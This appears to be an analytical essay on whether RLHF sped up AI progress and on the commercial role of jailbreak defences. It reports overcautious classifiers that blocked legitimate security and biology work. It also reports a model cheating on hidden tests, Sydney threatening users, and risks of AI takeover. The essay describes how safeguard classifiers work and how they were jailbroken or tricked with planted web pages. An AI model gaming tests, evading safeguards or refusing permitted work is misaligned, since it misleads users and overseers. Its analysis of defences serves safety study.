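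He later took part of this back. Effects don't have to add up to 100 per cent, but variances do, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. Suppose investment in a given year typically differs from expectations by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could then each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². On those figures, a $10 billion effect from the year's most successful product is not absurd.

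Habryka instead based his number on a guess that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including start-ups and internal spending at companies such as Google. He thought the total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. Products would therefore account for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of that. Even 40 per cent wouldn't have seemed crazy to him. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

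Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he more or less accepted the figure. Ten billion dollars is 5 per cent of $200 billion and 2 per cent of $500 billion. Christiano guessed that a rise of this size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, forward by one to two weeks. If the rise lasted only a year, he expected less than a week. Another participant thought Habryka's total was much too high and guessed that the big companies would invest about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent of that. Even a large error in the total therefore doesn't change the answer much.

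Neither man explained how he got from money to weeks, but a simple formula gives similar results:

weeks gained = 52 × *T* × *s* × *e* × *m*

Here *T* is the number of years the extra spending lasts and *s* is its share of all AI investment. *e* is the percentage by which research speeds up when spending rises by 1 per cent. It is probably well below 1, because a bigger budget doesn't immediately produce more good researchers. *m* is how much more the extra money does for AGI than the average dollar spent on AI. With *e* at 0.3 and *s* at 2–5 per cent, the results are:

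| Extra spending | *T* | *m* | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts one year | 1 | 1 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Lasts three years | 3 | 1 | 0.9–2.3 |
| Lasts three years and mostly goes to AGI | 3 | 4 | 3.7–9.4 |

With *m* at 1, the results are close to Christiano's guesses. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly to that goal. That multiplier accounts for part of his final estimate of 8–16 weeks. The rest comes from a possibility he considered unlikely but serious, that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. Other values of *e* and *T* would work just as well, so the fit shows only that the guesses are consistent with each other. The table also shows that the two men disagreed about how much the $10 billion would speed up AGI, although they agreed on the amount.

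Ten billion dollars looks tiny next to today's investment in AI, which accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to *What just happened?*. Some of that boom would have come without ChatGPT, so Christiano suggested asking how much money ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. He thought the public would have noticed how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most fifteen weeks, and AGI by less, since researchers would have kept working in the meantime. But this assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on the same date, and in a form that ordinary people could easily use, without having seen ChatGPT succeed.

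Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT sped AI up by one to four weeks, all things considered. Habryka worried at least as much about how many companies the release had drawn into the race. He expected regulation to be much harder with both Microsoft and Google competing, though someone replied that very large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

### Chatbots without RLHF

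All these figures are for ChatGPT. RLHF's share of the credit depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without it, and there is some evidence about that.

OpenAI sold two versions of GPT-3.5 to programmers. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written examples and model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It then added reinforcement learning against a reward model to make text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, someone who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year said the big improvement came between plain GPT-3 and 002, and the step from 002 to 003 was much less clear. Someone else had tried 002 in small Turing tests and been unimpressed, but found ChatGPT obviously better at conversation on the day it came out. These are anecdotes, and they don't quite match the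 results in InstructGPT, where labellers clearly preferred the feedback-trained model to one that had only imitated.

OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, which could account for some of the difference between them. Because 002 already relied on human ratings to choose its examples, the comparison tests what reinforcement learning added, not what human feedback added. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, reinforcement learning deserves less of the credit for ChatGPT, but alignment research may deserve almost as much as before, because InstructGPT used both methods.

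Habryka thought he had found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, was notorious for insulting and threatening users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations but hadn't used RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, RLHF determined whether a company could sell a chatbot.

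This is weaker than it looks. *What just happened?* states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, but Habryka had only Gwern's conjecture. Another participant accepted the conjecture but concluded that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's early chatbot LaMDA did, although both lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find, which didn't work on ChatGPT because it couldn't search. Microsoft kept the product going and limited the length of conversations, which is the kind of crude fix Christiano had in mind.

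Sydney does suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. One participant guessed that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how bad its bad answers are. If so, average scores on ordinary tasks would be a very poor measure of RLHF's commercial value. But not every customer cares about the worst case. Another participant said he generates five answers and keeps the best.

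Later experiments fit this guess fairly well. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 per cent of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent. But it responded safely to only 24 of 30 sensitive requests, and to 6 of the 10 that were plainly malicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a poor answer.

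In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that replaces fine-tuning with general instructions and as few as three example answers placed before each request. In an evaluation judged mainly by GPT-4, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat versions that developers had fine-tuned or trained with RLHF. The researchers also found that fine-tuning mostly changed a model's style, including its use of safety disclaimers, and left most of its word choices unchanged.

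Both studies used newer models than GPT-3 and came out after ChatGPT had shown what a good assistant sounds like. They show that an appealing chatbot without RLHF was technically possible, but not that a company would have built one in 2022 or been willing to release it. Christiano therefore seems broadly right about what made ChatGPT attractive. Habryka's figure of at least half is plausible only if OpenAI could not have released the chatbot without the reliability that RLHF added. Half of his 8–16 weeks is one to two months. If RLHF accounted for, say, a tenth of Christiano's one to four weeks, it brought AGI forward by less than three days.

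### "Someone else would have done it"

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, someone else might have developed the method if its inventors hadn't. Christiano never doubted that somebody would develop it. John Schulman thinks his team, which built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good, because it specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

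If others were about to do the same work, doing it first did little harm but also gained little for safety. Christiano answers that most research makes a difference by getting results sooner. The harm also comes from getting results sooner, so he has to claim that the head start helped safety more than the acceleration hurt it. He admits that the head start helped less than he had hoped, because the methods meant to follow RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, mostly didn't work on GPT-3. He had expected them to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suited small models, and he finds this the most compelling argument that his work made little difference.

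Habryka wasn't convinced that Schulman counted as someone else. Schulman also cared about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial obstacle. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at another company with no ties to Christiano. Anthropic didn't qualify because it had many former OpenAI staff. Habryka overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving led that work, so it wasn't independent either.

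Richard Ngo turned this into a general accusation in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He argues that the people most likely to build a chatbot if OpenAI didn't were also alignment researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it. He calls this, at the very least, a colossal failure of coordination.

Each researcher's reasoning can be sound and the combined result still bad. Suppose that three safety-minded teams would finish a popular chatbot in January, March and May, and that a fourth team, with no interest in safety, would finish its own two years after the first. If only the January team holds back, the chatbot arrives two months later. If only the March or May team holds back, the arrival date doesn't change. Every team can truthfully say that its own work hardly matters, but together the three bring the chatbot forward by two years.

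Something like this happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic already had a usable chatbot but, by Dario Amodei's account, had held it back for fear of speeding up the race. Anthropic's restraint gained very little, as the "someone else" argument predicts, but the "someone else" was OpenAI, which, as Ngo says, was full of people who worried about AI safety.

In the discussion under Ngo's essay, one participant guessed that the AI safety community had sped AI up by 24 to 48 months at the very most, which would also be the most time its members could have gained by holding back together. This estimate covers much more than RLHF, above all the decision to build bigger language models. Others stressed that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many university groups would have carried on regardless. Ngo recounts that Amodei led the scaling up of GPT-3 to 10,000 graphics chips, partly on the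 grounds that good safety research needed stronger models, and that Christiano opposed this inside OpenAI. Christiano has said that the main case against safety researchers is that they helped to train language models, not that they developed RLHF.

The estimates are therefore less contradictory than they look, because each removes something different from history:

| Who made the estimate | What they imagine removing | AGI brought forward by |
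|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT and the investment it attracted | 8–16 weeks |
| A participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay | The whole AI safety community | 2–4 years at most |

### Whether early gains compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that all such small estimates leave out compounding. Progress speeds up later progress, so a slight gain now could bring disaster much closer. For example, if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion for AI and that money grows by 20 per cent a year, it will exceed $12 billion in ten years.

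The sum is right but doesn't support the conclusion, as a commenter explained. Suppose capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, so *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*).

A discovery that multiplies *C* by 1 + ε makes every later level of capability arrive earlier by the same interval, ln(1 + ε)/*k*. For example, if all AI investment is $200 billion and grows by 20 per cent a year, an extra $2 billion puts it ln 1.01 ÷ ln 1.2 years ahead, or about 20 days. Ten years later, the extra money and the total have both grown about sixfold, so the lead is still 20 days.

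The same holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. A one-off gain then makes all later progress arrive earlier by a fixed amount, which is the time everyone else would have needed to catch up. Christiano was trying to estimate this amount.

Factors outside the curve can change the lead. It grows if the gain attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed away, as Habryka believes ChatGPT did, and shrinks if AI also depends on something the gain doesn't speed up, such as a limited supply of chips.

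### Overhangs

An overhang is unused potential that, once people start to exploit it, lets AI advance suddenly. It may consist of chips not yet used for AI, money that investors would spend if they understood what AI could do, or a model's undiscovered abilities. The idea goes back at least to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson.

Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower for a while and then faster and more abrupt as they realised their mistake. He would much rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If nobody can spend more than $100 billion on training one system, developers who are spending $1 billion can still increase their budget a hundredfold in a rush, while those who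 are spending $10 billion can increase it only tenfold. He wants the final stage of progress to be slow because he expects most of the useful safety work to happen then, when researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. He thinks the faster progress later would have cancelled most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

Ngo thinks this kind of reasoning is very easy to abuse. People choose whichever part of AI progress they want to speed up and assume that something else will limit AI later. But somebody in AI safety has found a reason to speed up almost every part, including algorithms, investment and public understanding, so few limits remain. The supply of chips was the best candidate for a limit, but the boom has weakened it by pouring money into chips and data centres. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress would reduce the overhang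 of computing power. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories.

He adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If they are right, he argues, everything people did to use up the hardware overhang only brought the singularity closer.

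Several readers replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. They said nobody had denied that capabilities work makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The claim is that if AI reaches a given level earlier, it will advance to the next more slowly, because fewer chips will exist then. This applies even to a software-only singularity, which should run more slowly on less hardware. Another reader added that the rush to build chips would have come whenever the race began, and would have been steeper if the race had begun later.

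This answers Ngo's original objection, but he could still make a good reply about timing. One participant expects AI to start improving its own software before the industry has used up the overhang, while spending on hardware is growing fastest. If so, efforts to use it up early would have been about as badly timed as possible. A defender of the argument conceded that impressive demonstrations of AI can attract investment in hardware and so undo the benefit. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, still finds most of Christiano's reasons for developing RLHF sound, but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

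RLHF fits the overhang argument poorly. If it did little for ChatGPT, it sped AI up very little and can't have used up much of an overhang. But if it contributed a lot, it helped start a boom that now funds far more chips. The argument works best if RLHF had a moderate effect, showing people what models could do without changing how much they eventually spent on hardware.

### What a lost week costs

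Christiano has another reason not to worry much about a speedup of a few days. If RLHF brought ChatGPT and everything after it forward by a week, the world would still have as long as before between starting to take AI seriously and facing dangerous systems. The lost week would come from the years before ChatGPT, when, he points out, very few people were doing anything to reduce the risk. He considers time close to dangerous AI much more valuable, and he now thinks that period has begun.

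In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals of their own, and people have as little hope of stopping them as one person would have of stopping the American military. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he also sees a one in three chance that, unless developers slow down, they will have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The two figures are consistent if he thinks such a system would have about a 30 per cent chance of taking over.

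Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms immediately, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, in Patel's summary of his reasoning, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

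A pause in work on algorithms would itself create an overhang if companies kept buying chips. But it would also provide time at the stage where Christiano has always thought time most useful, so he hasn't really changed his mind. His 2023 argument is harder to reconcile with the current speed of AI. He argued that early progress would make this stage more gradual, but he now finds it fast enough to want part of it stopped. Defenders of the argument can say that it would have been faster still if RLHF and ChatGPT had come later, but nobody has found a way to test that.

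## How does resistance to jailbreaks affect whether a model can be released?

Defences against jailbreaks mostly protect people other than the customer, unlike feedback training, which gave customers something they wanted. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and the person typing it usually wants that help. If a chatbot helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the victims are the hospital and its patients, who have no contract with the company that sold the chatbot.

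Jailbreak defences are commercially valuable mainly because they let a company put a model on sale at all. A company may hold a model back because it fears lawsuits, a scandal, a government ban or the harm the model could do, and good defences weaken all of these reasons. Most customers never attempt a jailbreak and notice the defences only when they get in the way, though some customers do value them, such as a bank that doesn't want strangers to make its customer-service chatbot misbehave. Like other alignment work, the defences become more valuable as models improve, since a chatbot that provides no more chemistry information than a school textbook can be sold without them.

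### Safeguard classifiers

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests has never been enough, because users keep finding ways around it. Anthropic therefore also screens requests and answers with safeguard classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds these classifiers. It first writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. In the paper's example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. The company translates and rewords these, and disguises some in the style of known jailbreaks.

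Two classifiers are trained on this material. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises too high, the answer stops, even in mid-sentence. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate new training examples.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. They focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the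 prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did.

The researchers then built a more practical system and ran automated tests on it, using jailbreaks it had not been trained on. It refused over 95 per cent of the attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. On real traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of requests and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer. These increases are small, but they were measured on the system that faced automated attacks, whereas the thousands of hours of human effort went into attacking the prototype, which customers would have found more annoying.

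Anthropic's next system came a year later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the refusals and the computing power required had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier one. The new classifiers evaluate each answer together with the question, which made them harder to fool but at first increased computation by 50%. The team then reduced computation by screening every exchange with a probe and passing only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

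When the team ran the finished system silently alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of that traffic. It needed about a fortieth of the computing used by the version that ran a full classifier on everything. If the 2025 system added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed for an answer, the new one adds roughly 23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9 per cent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours of testing, although experts working outside the bounty programme had found some for an intermediate version.

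### Why refusals and computing costs matter

A defence against jailbreaks burdens the company and its customers when it refuses harmless requests or uses more electricity to screen them, and neither protects anyone. Sharma and colleagues explicitly aimed to keep such burdens low as well as to resist jailbreaks. They wanted answers to start appearing without delay and false alarms to be rare, so as not to frustrate legitimate users. Their stated goal was safeguards that "enable the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities."

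False alarms are a large problem because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in every million are dangerous (an invented figure) and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them, which is nine or ten. If it refuses 0.38 per cent of all traffic, it also refuses about 3,790 harmless requests. If it refuses 0.05 per cent, it refuses about 490 harmless ones. The public is equally safe in both cases, but at the lower rate 3,300 more harmless requests get an answer.

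Defences that need little compute can still improve safety indirectly. A company is more likely to leave them switched on when they add 1 per cent to the compute needed to run a model instead of 24, and it can use them on more subjects.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks and restricted its release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). It gave access to selected organisations, including Mozilla and Apple, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Day After Mythos* (mtslive) describes the programme as an effort to strengthen critical internet infrastructure before freely downloadable models gained the same abilities.

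Limiting access to selected customers is also a kind of safeguard, but it failed for Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model that day and kept using it regularly.

Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on better safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing organisations. They were the same model, but Fable 5 came with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. False alarms therefore did less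 harm, since most customers would rather have a weaker answer than none.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. The company could therefore offer the public nearly all the capability it had reserved for a small group. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

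Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of one. This was less than half the price of Mythos Preview but, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out, twice that of the company's Opus models. Vetted customers paid the same for Mythos 5 as everyone else paid for Fable 5, so Anthropic wasn't using the safeguards to charge more for an unrestricted version.

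The figure of 5 per cent of sessions cannot be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues achieved, because a session can contain many requests, any of which may set off a classifier. The research system also guarded only against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the weaker model. A classifier interferes with much more legitimate work when it restricts a subject that many people work in.

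Anthropic said it blocked such a wide range of requests partly because it wanted to release Fable "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." In the month before the launch, it also moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of people working on the problem, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, an approach the company calls a "safety margin."

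A company can partly make up for weaknesses in alignment research with a safety margin, refusing some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. If it can't reliably tell a security engineer from a criminal, it can still release the model and have it refuse both. Better classifiers let the company refuse fewer legitimate requests, so they affect how much of a model's value it can sell, as well as whether it can sell the model at all.

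*Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), an article for Ukrainian readers published three days after the launch, reports security researchers' complaints about Fable's restrictions. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything even indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, found that asking for secure code was enough to get the weaker model.

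The distillation classifier is a special case because it directly protects Anthropic's business. The company says a rival could copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards. That is a real danger, but a company with no interest in safety would also want to stop competitors from copying its best product.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

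According to Anthropic, the government issued the directive because of a jailbreak. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but the company learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to all companies would essentially force them to stop releasing new models.

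Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5. If these findings are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and only unlocked work that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming more often. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

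It isn't clear how much the new classifier contributed to this. Anthropic had spent the intervening weeks arguing that the original finding was minor, and it now also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and computing power for research. Any of these may have helped change officials' minds. But a reported jailbreak had taken the company's best product off the market, and the company was willing to make that product more irritating to use so that it could release it again.

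Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Its draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale would help engineers decide what to fix first. It would also give companies a way to argue that a minor jailbreak is no reason to withdraw a model. That argument is commercially important if, as Anthropic believes, no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak.

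### Fewer interruptions

After July, Anthropic worked on making its classifiers interrupt customers less. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says its latest biology safeguards reacted 85 per cent less often to harmless medical and elementary biology questions than those it had launched in June. Users of its programming tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for flaws in software, though it still couldn't write code to exploit them. A company can reduce refusals by recognising harmless requests more accurately or by forbidding less, and the percentage alone doesn't show which it has done.

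Anthropic risked losing business over its safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Businesses also disliked Anthropic's rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. More than 100 customers helped Anthropic design an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own systems. In the meantime, some customers could use Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched that summer. It kept no data, cost less to run and did better than Fable 5 at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

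Fable 5.1 also provides an unusually clean measurement of an alignment tax. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The two are the same model, so Fable 5.1's safeguards lowered its score by about five points. It still did much better than the original Fable 5, which had scored 42.0 per cent, so customers had good reason to buy the new model even with its safeguards.

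Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with a larger drop for cybersecurity than for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block the writing of exploits, practice break-ins to test a client's security, and most biology research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to all users because of these safeguards.

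People whose work the safeguards hinder can apply for access to Mythos through a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 within Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. There, Anthropic limits what the model can do instead of checking who the customer is.

OpenAI handles its most capable hacking models in much the same way. By June it was giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, Axios reported. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists GPT-6 Cyber separately from OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. The two competitors thus both offer a restricted version to the public and a freer one to people they have checked.

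### What decided the timing?

Anthropic says it held Mythos back in April because the safeguards weren't ready, and released Fable in June because they were. Its actions fit this explanation, since it named the condition in advance, moved staff to meet it and then launched the same kind of model with new classifiers. But Anthropic also decided what counted as ready, so it could have given the same explanation if it had wanted to launch in June for other reasons.

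The most serious rival explanation is a shortage of computing power. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics suspected Anthropic couldn't serve everyone who would want Mythos. Its services had become notoriously unreliable. Anthropic replied that its only motive was safety. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* repeated a theory that large new deals for computing power had made the June release possible.

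Computing capacity clearly limited how Anthropic sold Fable 5. The launch plan included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough computing power. A shortage explains a small launch in April and rationing in June fairly well, but it doesn't explain the classifiers. Sending requests to Opus 4.8 presumably saved some computing power, but not much if it happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic also more than halved the price, which a company short of capacity would be unlikely to do unless the new model was much cheaper to run.

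The two explanations can both be true. If a launch needs adequate safeguards, enough chips and the government's consent, then

release date = the latest of the dates on which each becomes available.

Suppose the classifiers are ready in June and the chips in August. Finishing the classifiers in May wouldn't bring the launch forward, but finishing them in September would delay it. Safeguards can therefore be a condition of release even if improving them doesn't always make the release earlier. For Fable 5, nobody outside the company knows which condition was met last.

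The shutdown in June is better evidence than the launch. Anthropic had already found enough capacity to sell the model, so a shortage of chips can't explain why access ended three days later, and neither can marketing or competition. But officials were reacting to a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. The government's opinion of a company's defences can therefore decide whether a model stays on sale, though that opinion may have little to do with how much danger the defences prevent.

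Marketing might explain some of the language about Mythos, but it does not explain well the months of blocked requests and an unpopular rule about data, which drove some paying customers to look elsewhere. Warning that a product is too powerful for the public also advertises it, and Lee noted that outside analysis had begun to suggest the model was less fearsome than claimed. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why the company released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, and says this question gives cynics their best argument.

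Competition explains Anthropic's hurry to release Fable 5.1. OpenAI's Astra was overdue, and people expected Anthropic to file for its share offering that month. Gavin Baker, an investor, called releasing Fable 5.1 before Astra "quite a flex." Pressure from rivals makes safeguards more important commercially, because a company that is desperate to launch gains more from anything that lets it do so. It also gives the company a reason to narrow the safety margin. Before the release, Anthropic had two outside organisations test the cybersecurity safeguards, along with automated testing by the security firm Gray Swan, and it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of the most severe kind. That is some reassurance that the company hadn't sacrificed safety for convenience.

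The classifiers probably didn't bring forward public access to such models by much. According to Anthropic's own figures from November, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on two programming tests. Without classifiers, the public might have waited a few months for a comparable model from OpenAI. But OpenAI also restricts what most customers can do with its hacking models. If every leading company needs defences before it will launch, the research may have brought forward the whole group's products by more than it did any one company's. Several safety-minded teams together may have brought forward the chatbot in the same way.

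A public launch also speeds up AI research less than it might seem to. Launching Mythos brought in revenue and gave researchers elsewhere a better tool, but it gave Anthropic no new ability because its own researchers could already use the model.

### Models without such defences

Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of these open-weight models. Moonshot can screen requests on its own website, but it can't make people run a classifier on a copy they have downloaded. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a condition that some companies set for releasing their most capable models, and that a government may enforce against companies within its reach, rather than a general condition of releasing AI.

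Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the results in the Amazon report. This supports Anthropic's complaint that the government had withdrawn a protected product over something people could do with an unprotected one, but it doesn't show that Kimi was as dangerous as Mythos. The flaws were fairly simple, and even Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model Anthropic tested, could write the same demonstration, so the test doesn't measure how much better Mythos is at harder attacks.

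If open-weight models stay well behind Anthropic's, the company's safeguards will keep the most dangerous abilities away from most people for as long as the gap lasts. Glasswing's partners can use that time to repair their software, and the repairs will still protect them after attackers catch up. If open-weight models catch up quickly, the classifiers will protect the public only briefly but will keep inconveniencing Anthropic's customers. Anthropic would then have a strong commercial reason to relax the classifiers, and could reasonably argue that doing so made little difference to safety.

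## Which safety problems do companies have a commercial reason to solve?

A company's commercial reason to fix a safety problem depends largely on who is harmed if it doesn't. The harm may fall on its own customers, on people who never bought anything from it, or on people who will have to live with later, more capable systems.

Customers lose out when an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, does those tasks badly or cheats. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model slipped code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests for its task. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. A programmer who relies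 on such an agent may get software that passes every test but doesn't work. Programmers tend to notice this and can switch to a competitor, so OpenAI has a business reason to stop the cheating.

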